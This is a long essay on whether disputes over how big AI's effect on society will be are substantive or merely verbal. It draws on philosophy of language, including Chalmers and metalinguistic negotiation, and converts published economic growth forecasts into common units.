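# Whether disagreements about the size of AI's effect on society are substantive or merely verbal

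## People who agree that AI matters and differ on how much

Two texts about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), published in April 2025, found far more readers than their authors expected. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April, describes a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and, during 2027, develop systems that surpass every human at every task. It predicts that the effect of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute on 15 April. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic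 policies.

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both treat AI as important. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote near the start of the latter that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact". Readers still took the two texts as opposites. In *Two Paths for A.I.*, an essay for the New Yorker, Rothman called the two teams' views from a year earlier "diametrically opposed". By September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) were responding in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to people who had looked for a middle ground between the two. Yet that November the two teams agreed in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

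The dispute has continued as newer systems have replaced those of 2025. As of December 2026, the leading AI models work as agents that take on whole software jobs, often ones that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. By May of that year, the evaluator METR had found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The figure appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

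That progress has not brought agreement on how much AI matters. In the "Late 2026" chapter of *AI 2027*, the public has accepted that AI is the next big thing but is still asking: "Bigger than social media? Bigger than smartphones? Bigger than fire?" Something close to this happened between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts where AI will rank in 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. On this scale, credit cards are a technology of the "decade", electricity of the "century", agriculture of the "millennium", and the rise of humans is at the "epoch" level. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking at "century", 24% at "millennium" and 11% at "epoch", a total of 70% for electricity's level or above.

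An average of this kind can come from experts who disagree with one another or from experts who are all equally unsure. The level each expert thought most likely is more informative. Among those who had also answered the previous summer, 53% chose "century" and the rest chose other levels. The ratings don't show why they differed. One expert may expect AI to have a larger effect than another does, or may have a different idea of what it takes to rank with agriculture.

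### Four reasons for an apparent disagreement

Ruth and Omar are neighbours in a town that is about to get a railway station. Both think the station matters. Ruth says its effect will be huge, and Omar says the station will be a modest improvement.

They may expect different things to happen. Ruth thinks 5,000 people a day will use the station within a year, and Omar thinks 500. They can settle this with evidence, by looking at passenger counts from similar towns now and at the counts from their own station a year after it opens.

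Suppose instead that both expect 5,000 passengers and a commute twenty minutes shorter. Ruth values those minutes above almost anything else the town could offer, because she would spend them with her children. Omar thinks they matter little compared with clean air and old friends nearby, which the station won't change. They value the same outcome differently, so counting passengers won't change either person's mind. If anything could, it would be moral argument about how much weight to give time with one's family or the life of a neighbourhood.

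They may also be answering different questions. Ruth is thinking of the whole region in 2050, when a new suburb may have grown up around the station, while Omar is thinking of their own street next year, so both can be right. They need a shared question that specifies the quantity, the place and the date. From here on, the *magnitude* of an effect means its size once all three are specified.

Finally, Ruth and Omar might agree on every forecast, care about the same things to the same degree, and have the same street and year in mind. Ruth calls a change "huge" if she notices it every day, while Omar keeps the word for changes as big as the town doubling in size. They differ only in how they use the word, so defining it ends the argument, unless one of them has a reason to fight over the word itself. Theories of verbal dispute treat that case separately.

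The clearest conflict of expectations about AI concerns recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project team behind the 2027 scenario, predicts that such a loop will begin within 2 to 10 years and end in systems that overturn any present estimate of what AI cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a loop would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems themselves, where better technical design cannot remove them.

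Differences in values are harder to isolate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and members of the public about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. About two thirds of each group (68.4% and 66.7%) expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, but 57.5% of the experts expected AI's overall effect to be positive, against 42.0% of the public. The public may give relationships more weight, but the gap could also come entirely from different expectations, since 72.7% of the experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, against 48.6% of the public.

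Karger, Kuusela and colleagues observed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that discussions of AI and the economy often conflate three questions: how capable AI will become, what capable AI will do to output and jobs, and what governments should do about it. When one person says that AI will be enormous and another replies that its effect will be modest, the first may be talking about capability and the second about output. The two camps of April 2025 also differ on which questions are useful to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the other side often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. When they are then asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to answer because they do not think that dated scenarios so far out are a useful exercise.

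Some of the disagreement is about the word "normal". In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asked how anyone could call the sort of advanced system that might exist in Narayanan's version of the future normal technology. The contributor was objecting to the label, not the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point. They write that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have signalled their opposition to the idea that AI is an exception among technologies.

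It matters which of the four causes is at work, because each needs a different remedy. More data will not settle a difference in values, and agreeing on a definition will not establish when self-improvement begins. The parties themselves disagree about what divides them. The AI Futures Project insists that it really does expect much faster progress. Narayanan and Kapoor found that a reply by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, mostly talked past them and misidentified the decisive points of disagreement. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) calls the quarrel over "normal" "so much more than a war over a word". He may well be right about the debate as a whole, but some of the exchanges within it would still be merely verbal, and finding out which ones requires examining them one at a time.

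### The economic terms

Many of the numbers in this debate come from economics. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* defines U.S. gross domestic product (GDP) as the total value of the goods and services the country produces, minus the value of those used up in producing them. The subtraction avoids counting a baker's flour twice, once as flour and once as part of the bread. "Real" GDP also leaves out the effect of rising prices.

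The growth rate is the percentage by which real GDP rises over a year. Statisticians often report a single quarter's growth at an annual rate, meaning the growth that would result if that pace lasted a full year. These figures vary widely from quarter to quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gave a first estimate of 3.4% for the third quarter, after 2.2% for the second. Forecasts about AI mostly concern average growth over years or decades, and one good quarter is weak evidence about those averages.

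A percentage point is the unit for differences between percentages. If growth goes from 2% to 3.5%, it has risen by 1.5 percentage points, or 75%. A reader who confuses the two can mistake a small forecast for a large one.

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital (machines, buildings, software and the like) combined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates this with three firms that dig trenches. At the first, ten people with hand tools dig a mile a day. At the second, two people with an excavator also dig a mile a day, so their labour productivity is five times as high. But the excavator costs as much as eight more workers, so both firms use the same total inputs to produce the same output, and their TFP is equal. The third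 firm also has two people and an excavator but digs a mile and a half a day, perhaps because of better training or scheduling, so its TFP is 50% higher.

The two measures are related by a formula, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook gives as an approximation:

growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour worked) + (labour's share of costs × growth in the skill and experience of the workforce)

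In an economy where capital's share is one third, skills stay the same, TFP grows by 1% a year and capital per hour grows by 3%, labour productivity grows by 2%. If a boom in data centres doubles the growth of capital per hour to 6%, labour productivity grows by 3%, while TFP growth stays at 1%. So one economist can forecast that AI will add one percentage point to productivity growth and another that it will add nothing, and they don't disagree if the first means labour productivity and the second means TFP. GDP also depends on how many hours people work, so a country whose workforce is shrinking can have fast productivity growth and slow GDP growth.

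Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular, productive use, which takes much longer than releasing a product. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people who call the adoption of AI unprecedentedly fast are often thinking only of the release. They give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after the first of these came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. People who count everyone with access to a new capability will therefore find faster diffusion than people who count only those using it, even if they agree on the facts.

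### Why small differences in growth matter

Growth compounds because each year's increase adds to the base for the next. Output growing at a rate *g*, written as a decimal, doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 35 years at 2% a year and about 20 at 3.5%. Over a 70-year lifetime, an economy growing at 2% becomes four times as large, and one growing at 3.5% becomes eleven times as large.

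Both rates come from the study by Karger and colleagues. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict medium-run growth of 2.0% for the United States. The economists surveyed in the study forecast 3.5% if AI advances so rapidly that by 2030 it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and 2.5% without that assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, puts the American economy of 2050 at $43.7 trillion with 2.5% growth and $54.7 trillion with 3.5%.

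Two people who both say "a modest boost" can therefore expect outcomes $11 trillion a year apart without noticing. People can also make the same forecast and describe it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the United States last had a ten-year stretch of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001, so someone who expects 3.5% can fairly call it a return to the 1990s. Someone else who expects 3.5% but is thinking of the extra $11 trillion can call it enormous.

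## What makes a dispute merely verbal

In *Pragmatism* (1907), the American philosopher William James describes a group of people arguing about a man and a squirrel. The man walks round a tree while the squirrel clings to the far side of the trunk, moving as he moves, so that the trunk is always between them and they always face each other. The group agrees that the man goes round the tree, but not on whether he goes round the squirrel. James replies that it depends on what they mean by "going round". The man passes to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west of it, and in that sense he goes round it. But he never gets to its side or its back, and in that sense he doesn't. Once they make this distinction, James says, "there is no occasion for any farther dispute."

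The people in the story agreed about where the man and the squirrel had been at every moment, and differed only over which movements to call "going round". In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers generalizes from cases like this. He proposes that a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about what a term in it means and dispute the sentence wholly because of that. The dispute is partly verbal if it arises partly from the difference over meaning and partly from a disagreement about the world.

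The definition applies to particular people, not to sentences. Suppose two witnesses agree that the man circled some animal, but one thinks it was a squirrel and the other a mouse. They might argue over the same words, "the man went round the squirrel", but their dispute would be about which animal it was. So we can ask whether Ruth and Omar, say, are having a verbal dispute when they argue about whether AI is a big deal, but not whether "AI is a big deal" is a verbal question in itself.

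A dispute can be merely verbal even when both sides use their words with the same meaning and one denies what the other asserts. *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness* (Brendan Balcerak Jackson, 2014) gives an example. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on Earth. Guido, a German who speaks good English, says there are far fewer, because he has confused the English "billion", a thousand million, with the German "Billion", a million million. Both are speaking English and intend the ordinary English meaning, so Guido denies what Fozzy asserted, and he is wrong. Yet they have the same idea of how many people there are. Chalmers's definition covers the case because it depends on what people believe about a word's meaning, and Guido has a false belief about "billion".

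### The method of elimination

One could try to expose a verbal dispute by asking both sides to define their terms, but people can use a word perfectly well without being able to define it. Chalmers's test, the method of elimination, doesn't require definitions. It has three steps:

1. Ban the suspect word, along with its synonyms. If "big" goes, "huge" has to go too, or it will simply take over the same job.
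2. In the vocabulary that remains, look for a sentence that one side accepts and the other rejects, where the new disagreement is not itself verbal.
3. Check that the new disagreement is part of the old one. Roughly, if the two sides came to agree that the new sentence is true, they would agree on the original sentence as well, and the same if they came to agree that it is false.

If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they now have something clearer to argue about. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably wholly verbal. If the new sentence contains another suspicious word, they can ban that word too and start again.

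If people arguing over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer stop using the word "murderer", they still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, and that is a large part of their original disagreement. People arguing over whether Pluto is a planet, by contrast, agree about its size and orbit, and without the word "planet" they have trouble finding anything about Pluto to disagree on.

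They may still disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition. Settling that might well settle the argument about Pluto, so the sentence "astronomers should respect tradition" seems to pass the third step. Chalmers excludes it because it bears on Pluto only through a decision about how to use "planet". Without this exclusion, almost any quarrel over a word would count as substantive, since people usually have some reason for preferring one usage to another.

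A variant of the method suits arguments of the form "What is X?". Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. Chalmers bans "freedom" and replaces it with "freedom-1" for the first ability and "freedom-2" for the second. The philosophers may still disagree, for example about whether anyone can be morally responsible without freedom-2. But if they agree about what each kind of freedom is worth and what follows from having it, their dispute was merely verbal.

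Chalmers answers that nothing about human choice now depends on which of the two *is* freedom, even if a philosopher insists that this is the real question and is still open. There may be a fact about how English speakers use the word, which a linguist could investigate, but anyone interested in choice and responsibility doesn't need to know it.

### Where the method runs out

Chalmers presents the method as a rule of thumb, and it has gaps. It relies on people recognising a clear case of substantive disagreement. A failed search also proves little if the two sides gave up early or if neither thought of the right sentence. That matters for a subject as wide as AI, where people who agree about jobs and economic growth may never have compared their views on war or medicine.

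Banning a word can also leave people unable to state a substantive disagreement, because the language has no other words for it. In a language whose only adjective was "tall", banning "tall" would do this to people who disagreed about someone's height. English has many more words, but Chalmers thinks a few of them express concepts too basic to be explained in other terms. "Ought" is one candidate. A follower of Kant and a consequentialist (who judges acts by their results) can agree on every non-moral fact about a lie and still disagree about whether it was right. Without "right", "ought" and other moral words, they couldn't state their disagreement, but they would still disagree. "Conscious" and "exist" may be similar. Two people could know everything about a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether the mouse has experiences. Chalmers calls these *bedrock disputes*.

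Few words are bedrock, meaning so basic that a substantive disagreement involving them may be impossible to restate in other terms. If two people agree about everything else concerning a vehicle and differ only over whether it is a "car", their dispute is verbal, and the same is true of "big". "Important" is harder to classify. Two people might agree on every effect AI will have and still disagree about how much people ought to care about one of them. "Ought" may be bedrock, so the fact that they couldn't restate their disagreement in other terms would not show that it was verbal.

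Daniel Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, objects that the idea of bedrock makes it too easy to count a dispute as substantive. In an example he borrows from Chalmers, a human and a Martian look at two apples on a table. The human counts two objects and the Martian counts three, because for Martians the pair of apples is also an object. Agreeing that the table holds two human-style objects and three Martian-style ones may not settle the matter. The human may insist that the third thing doesn't *really* exist, and the Martian that it does, because each has a different basic concept of existence. Chalmers would have to class this as a substantive dispute. Cohnitz thinks they are still talking past each other, but at a level where neither has the concepts to notice, and he calls this a "deep conceptual disagreement". If Cohnitz is right, a dispute that survives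 every attempt at rewording may still not be about the world.

### Rival definitions

Other philosophers have kept the core of Chalmers's account but changed which disputes count as merely verbal. Carrie Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, points out that two actors on a stage, or someone playing devil's advocate, may look as if they are having a verbal dispute when they are not having a dispute at all. For Jenkins, a merely verbal dispute requires two people who argue sincerely and don't disagree about the subject, but seem to because they use some piece of language differently. She drops the requirement that drawing a distinction would end the argument, so two people who keep arguing after someone has explained the misunderstanding can still be having a merely verbal dispute. J. T. M. Miller, in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, keeps Jenkins's framework and adds common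 ground, which is roughly what the participants in a conversation jointly take for granted. Miller argues that this better explains the case of the devil's advocate.

Cohnitz accepts the demand for sincerity but also requires that at least one of the parties believe there is a disagreement, since onlookers may see a dispute where neither party does. On one reading of the history, the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine both held that the way to find out what exists is to see what the best scientific theories refer to, but they differed over whether to call this "ontology". Later readers saw a great controversy, though it is possible that neither man thought they disagreed about the method.

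Cohnitz also doubts that verbal disputes always come from beliefs about meaning, because young children use words competently before they can make judgements about them. He looks instead at how each person would apply the word across a range of possible situations. This suggests that asking people about specific cases would work better in practice than asking them for definitions, since someone who can't define "big deal" can usually say whether they would use the phrase if AI doubled the country's output, or if it raised output by 1%.

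Balcerak Jackson treats mere verbalness as a defect in a discussion. This makes it easier to resist the common inference that if two people are talking past each other, there is nothing to find out. Fozzy and Guido's exchange went wrong, but the size of the world's population is still a good question. Inga Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, objects that definitions like Chalmers's are based only on the meaning of the disputed sentence. She argues that they miss some cases that come up in philosophy and depend on more theory than necessary.

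The differences between definitions of a merely verbal dispute matter less for arguments about the size of AI's effect than they may seem to. Viktoria Knoll notes that many of the philosophers who disagree about the definition would count the confusion over "billion" as a textbook case. They disagree mostly about cases involving actors, onlookers and Martians. Ordinary adjectives pose a harder problem for the whole approach.

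### Words of size

A person is tall only in comparison with some group, the *comparison class*, and beyond some height, the *threshold*. Chalmers imagines one speaker who says that Michael Jordan is tall, meaning tall for an academic, and another who says he isn't, meaning tall for a basketball player. Both could know Jordan's height to the centimetre. "Big", "rich", "cold" and "spicy" work the same way, and people rarely state the class or the threshold in ordinary conversation.

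A listener can use a sentence about size to learn how big something is if they know the threshold for the word, or to learn about the threshold if they know the size. The linguist Chris Barker calls the second use "sharpening" and illustrates it with a party where the physicist Richard Feynman is standing in plain view. A visitor from abroad asks what counts as tall around here, and someone answers, "Feynman is tall." The visitor can already see Feynman's height, so they learn only that the local threshold for "tall" is no higher than that. When someone says that AI's effect will be big, the listener usually knows neither what effect the speaker expects nor the speaker's threshold for "big", and can't learn both from the sentence alone.

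"Big" is also less definite than "tall" because it doesn't specify what to measure. The effect might be on output, jobs or how people spend their evenings. The Nate Silver scale compares AI with other technologies but doesn't set exact thresholds. "Normal" and "transformative" raise similar problems.

People who use a vague word like "tall" will hardly ever have exactly the same threshold in mind. Martín Abreu Zavaleta's *Disagreement Lost* (2021) turns this into a puzzle. A natural criterion is that a dispute is more than verbal only if both sides take the disputed sentence to express the same claim. Suppose Anna says "Carla is tall" and Bob says "No, she isn't." If Anna's threshold is 1.80 metres and Bob's is 1.81, they take the sentence to express different claims. So many thresholds are equally reasonable that it would be a coincidence if theirs matched exactly. The same goes for any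 vague word, even "quesadilla", since people may differ slightly on how much cheese one needs. The criterion therefore implies that nearly every ordinary dispute is merely verbal, which is absurd.

One could relax the criterion and ask only that the two sides' claims can't both be true. This helps when Anna has the higher threshold. If she means that Carla is at least 1.81 metres tall, and Bob means that Carla is under 1.80, they contradict each other although they use the word differently. But if Anna has the lower threshold, both can be right. Suppose Anna and Bob each pick at random from *n* equally likely thresholds. The chance that Anna's is at least as high as Bob's is

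(1 + 2 + … + *n*) / *n*² = (*n* + 1) / 2*n*

With ten thresholds, this probability is 0.55, and it falls towards one half as the number of thresholds grows. An ordinary argument about someone's height would then be about as likely to be verbal as not.

Abreu Zavaleta's own solution is that a dispute is more than verbal if some actual fact makes both sides' versions of the sentence true, or makes both false. If Carla is 1.90 metres tall, that fact makes it true both that she is at least 1.80 metres tall and that she is at least 1.81. Bob is then wrong by his own standard as well as by Anna's. The dispute is merely verbal only if Carla's height falls in the one-centimetre gap between the two thresholds, which is unlikely.

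Small differences in how people use a word are harmless, but large ones can make a dispute merely verbal. Suppose one diner calls a soup salty if it is at least 0.1% salt, and another only if it is at least 0.5%. At 0.2% salt, they disagree about whether the soup is salty, and each is right by their own standard. At 0.6%, the soup is salty by both standards, so a diner who says "not salty" is mistaken about the soup. People's thresholds for calling AI's effect on society large may be much further apart, because one person may be thinking of the smartphone and another of the discovery of fire, and a great many possible futures lie in between.

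Abreu Zavaleta's criterion is awkward to apply to forecasts. If two people argue today about AI's effect in 2040, whether their dispute is merely verbal would depend on what happens by then. Chalmers's definition is easier to apply, since it depends on what the two people expect and mean now. Abreu Zavaleta's criterion is more useful afterwards, for deciding whether anyone was wrong.

### When the label matters

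People sometimes have good reason to engage in a verbal dispute. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell describe two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have just tasted the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and no fact about English or about their kitchen determines how hot a dish must be to count as spicy. But once everyone agrees that a dish is spicy, the cooks stop making it hotter. Each is trying to get the other to adopt a threshold because it will affect how hot the chili ends up.

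Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which the parties use a word in competing ways and thereby argue, usually without saying so, about how they should use it. Taken literally, what Oscar and Callie say may be true by their own thresholds. They still disagree, because Callie rejects Oscar's view that they should use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili.

A dispute over the meaning of a word can have serious consequences. The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The US Justice Department once counted only pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant bodily function. Two people who follow these different definitions can agree on exactly what waterboarding does to a prisoner and still dispute whether it is torture. Pointing out that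 they define the word differently would not end the argument, because laws and moral attitudes are attached to the word.

Chalmers accepts that what counts as torture may be a verbal issue at one level, but he reserves "merely verbal" for disputes in which nothing important depends on the word. He also thinks that how people should use a word is a substantive question, and that the argument about Pluto is best understood as an argument about how people should use "planet". So when the method of elimination shows that a dispute is verbal, one still has to find out whether anything important depends on how the word is used.

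Some philosophers think Plunkett and Sundell diagnose metalinguistic negotiation too often. The most obvious difficulty is that the people involved would often deny they are arguing about language. In *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* (2023), Joanna Odrowąż-Sypniewska argues that the theory needs to explain why speakers don't realise what they are saying, and how an apparent argument about chili becomes an argument about "spicy". She finds Plunkett and Sundell's explanations unsatisfactory and concludes that such negotiations are less common than they suppose. Plunkett and Sundell grant in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021) that many speakers would strongly resist their analysis. They had already argued in 2013 that ordinary speakers are often mistaken about how their own language works. That is true, but it makes the diagnosis too easy to apply. It is much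 safer when the two sides have compared their views of the facts, found no difference, and kept arguing about the word.

The philosopher Herman Cappelen raises a different objection, that people who speak different languages can disagree about the same things, and it is hard to see how they could be negotiating over a word they don't share. A reply can be drawn from Plunkett and Sundell's 2013 paper. They imagine two planets whose inhabitants use "morally right" for different things, and point out that people on each planet have views about which concept should guide their lives before they hear of the other planet. Those views conflict whether or not the two sides ever talk. In a response to Cappelen, *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, they add that people in these disputes often care more about the issues behind the word than about the word itself, and are right to.

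### "AI is a big deal"

Ruth and Omar, the neighbours who argued over the railway station, are now arguing about whether AI is a big deal. Ruth says it is and Omar says it isn't. Suppose, for simplicity, that both judge AI only by how much higher it will make American output in 2040 than it would otherwise have been. Each has a forecast of that increase and a threshold for calling it a big deal. An observer could find the thresholds by asking whether they would call AI a big deal if the increase were 5%, or if it were 20%.

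| Ruth expects | Ruth's threshold | Omar expects | Omar's threshold | Their dispute over "big deal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 50% | Merely verbal |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | Partly verbal |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% | Substantive |

In the case where both expect 10%, we can bar "big deal", "huge", "revolutionary" and similar words, then look for something they still disagree about. Both say AI will raise output by at least 5% but not by at least 50%. If we use "big-1" for at least 5% and "big-2" for at least 50%, both would agree that AI is a big-1 deal but not a big-2 deal. Omar might say that the question is whether AI is *really* a big deal, but he could only be asking how people use the phrase, or how they should.

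In another case, Ruth expects AI to raise output by 30% and her threshold for a big deal is 20%, while Omar still expects 10% and still has a threshold of 50%. They can state a disagreement without the banned words, because Ruth thinks AI will raise output by at least 20% and Omar thinks it won't. If the evidence favours Omar's forecast, settling this disagreement also settles the original argument, because 10% is below Ruth's threshold and she will take back her claim. If it favours Ruth's, they will still disagree about whether AI is a big deal, because 30% is too little for Omar, but the rest of their argument will be about the word.

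If both sides use 20% as the threshold for a "big deal", they mean the same thing by the phrase and disagree only about whether AI will reach 20%. Evidence that settles this also settles whether AI will be a big deal.

In a variant of the partly verbal case, Ruth still forecasts 30% and Omar 10%, and Omar's threshold is still 50%, but Ruth's is now 5%. They still disagree about whether AI will raise output by 20%, and the gap between their forecasts is worth an enormous amount of money. But that disagreement no longer affects their argument over "big deal", because Ruth would still call AI a big deal if she accepted Omar's forecast, and Omar would still deny it if he accepted hers. Their argument over "big deal" is therefore merely verbal, and it may be keeping them from noticing their disagreement about output, which they ought to be discussing.

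Chalmers notes that agreement can also be merely verbal. Suppose Ruth expects 10% and has a threshold of 5%, while Omar now expects 60% and has a threshold of 50%. Both say that AI is a big deal, so they could miss that their forecasts are fifty percentage points apart.

Finally, suppose that in the merely verbal case, where both expect 10%, Ruth and Omar sit on the town council. The council has voted to pay for retraining local workers if it finds that AI is "a big deal". Ruth wants the retraining, and Omar would rather spend the money on the school roof. They still agree about what AI will do, but each now has a reason to insist on their own threshold, so it would be a mistake to tell them that they are only arguing about words. Even so, they might do better to drop the phrase and argue directly about how to spend the money.

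## What the size of AI's effect is measured in

When Ruth and Omar argued about whether AI is a big deal, they judged it by the same number, the rise in American output in 2040. Published claims are rarely this easy to compare. The question "How large is AI's effect?" has no answer until someone specifies the quantity, the place, the date, whether the figure is a total or a yearly change, and whether it is a forecast or only describes a scenario.

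Before looking for a verbal dispute, one can apply the *common-units test*, which is to restate both claims so that they match on all five points, converting figures where arithmetic allows. If the conflict disappears, the claims were compatible. If it remains, the parties probably expect different things, though the test can't show which of them is right.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates an economy in which machines become able to do every human task within 20 years. Output ends up growing by 18% a year while wages collapse, and everyone still has work because the model assumes it. The simulation fits both "AI will make the economy boom", which is about output, and "AI will ruin workers", which is about wages, even though the two sound like rival predictions.

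Even within one study, the estimated size of AI's effect depends on the country. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes a euro-area estimate by Bergeaud and colleagues, whose method gives a ten-year productivity gain of 1.5 percentage points for Ireland and 3.3 for Belgium. An Irish and a Belgian minister could therefore quote figures that differ by a factor of two without disagreeing about AI.

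Even careful authors can make estimates of AI's effect seem further apart than they are by comparing figures for different periods. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and by 3.7% by 2075. Karger and colleagues contrast its long-run effect, under 0.04 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with an estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The gap is at least tenfold partly because the OECD's figure covers ten years, while Penn Wharton's describes the distant future. Over the decade to 2035, Penn Wharton expects about 0.15 points a year, so the low end of the OECD's range is less than three times as high.

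Totals and yearly changes are just as easy to confuse. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describes an "extreme" scenario in which, by 2030, American GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15% a year. A headline could report either number as the size of AI's effect.

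The same economists told Karger and colleagues that they expected growth of 2.5%, or 3.5% if AI progressed rapidly. Comparing one economist's 2.5% with another's 3.5% would make them appear to disagree when they were answering different questions.

### Converting the published figures

A total rise of *T* over *n* years, with *T* written as a decimal, is the same as a yearly rise of

(1 + *T*)^(1/*n*) − 1

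For small totals, dividing by the number of years gives almost the same answer.

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published in a journal in 2025, he concludes that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. People still quote the 0.71% from an April 2024 draft, but both figures come to about 0.07 percentage points a year.

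AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares Acemoglu's 0.71% with Korinek and Suh's 18% and calls this a "25-fold difference", which understates the gap by a factor of roughly ten. The article divides 18 by 0.71, but Acemoglu's 0.71% is a total over ten years, while the 18% is annual. Acemoglu's figure is about 0.071% a year, and dividing 18 by that gives about 250. A fairer comparison subtracts the roughly 2% a year that Korinek and Suh's economy grows in their business-as-usual scenario, which leaves 16 points, or about 225 times Acemoglu's annual figure.

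The quadrillion dollars in the title is also a total. If American GDP starts at about $31 trillion in 2026, growing at 30% a year instead of 2% would make it about $290 trillion higher in 2035. Adding up the gaps for all ten years gives close to a quadrillion. That is a legitimate way to measure the effect, but a reader who takes the total for the difference in output in 2035 alone will overestimate that difference by a factor of more than three.

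The table below puts seven figures in the same units. The figures for Penn Wharton, the OECD, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Goldman Sachs come from passages Cunningham quotes. GATE is a model of AI and economic growth built by the research group Epoch AI. The multiples show how much output would grow over ten years, assuming 2% annual growth without AI, which alone would multiply output by 1.22.

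| Estimate | Quantity and place | Published figure | Points added to yearly growth | Output after ten years, as a multiple | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP, United States | At most 0.66% (draft: 0.71%) over ten years | 0.07 | 1.23 | Forecast |
| Penn Wharton | Productivity and GDP, United States | 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 | 1.24 | Forecast |
| IMF | Productivity, Europe | About 1% over five years | 0.2 | 1.24 | Forecast |
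| OECD (2024) | TFP, United States | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for a decade | 0.25 to 0.6 | 1.25 to 1.29 | Forecast |
| Goldman Sachs | Labour productivity, United States | Just under 1.5 points a year for ten years after widespread adoption | 1.5 | 1.41 | Forecast, start date open |
| Korinek and Suh | Output, model economy | 18% a year | 16 | 5.2 | Scenario |
| Epoch AI's GATE | World output | 30% a year | 27 | 13.8 | Scenario |

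For the two scenarios, the multiple uses the full published growth rate, and the added points are that rate minus ordinary growth of about 2% for Korinek and Suh's economy and 3% for the world. Cunningham's table lists 18% and 30% as growth in excess of the normal rate, but both are total growth rates.

The multiples also equate a point of TFP or labour productivity with a point of GDP growth. This somewhat understates the growth implied by the TFP estimates, because higher TFP also encourages investment. The OECD's economists convert their estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP into 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity, about 50% more.

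Some figures that look alike differ widely when converted to yearly rates. The IMF's 1% seems close to Acemoglu's 0.66%, but it accrues in half the time, so the yearly effect is about three times as large. Penn Wharton's 1.5% and Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points differ by a factor of ten, because Penn Wharton's is the total for a decade and Goldman Sachs's is per year. Korinek and colleagues may have overlooked this difference when they grouped both estimates as comparable to their "substantial" scenario, in which GDP is 8.3% higher by 2030. Penn Wharton's estimate is much closer to their "modest" scenario, in which GDP is 1.6% higher by then.

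### Forecasts and scenarios

The two largest figures in the table come from scenarios, which describe only what would happen if certain assumptions held. People regularly quote these figures as forecasts of what will happen.

Korinek and Suh present their 18% as part of a "numerical illustration". Once machines can do everything, growth in their model settles at

(*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) / *η*

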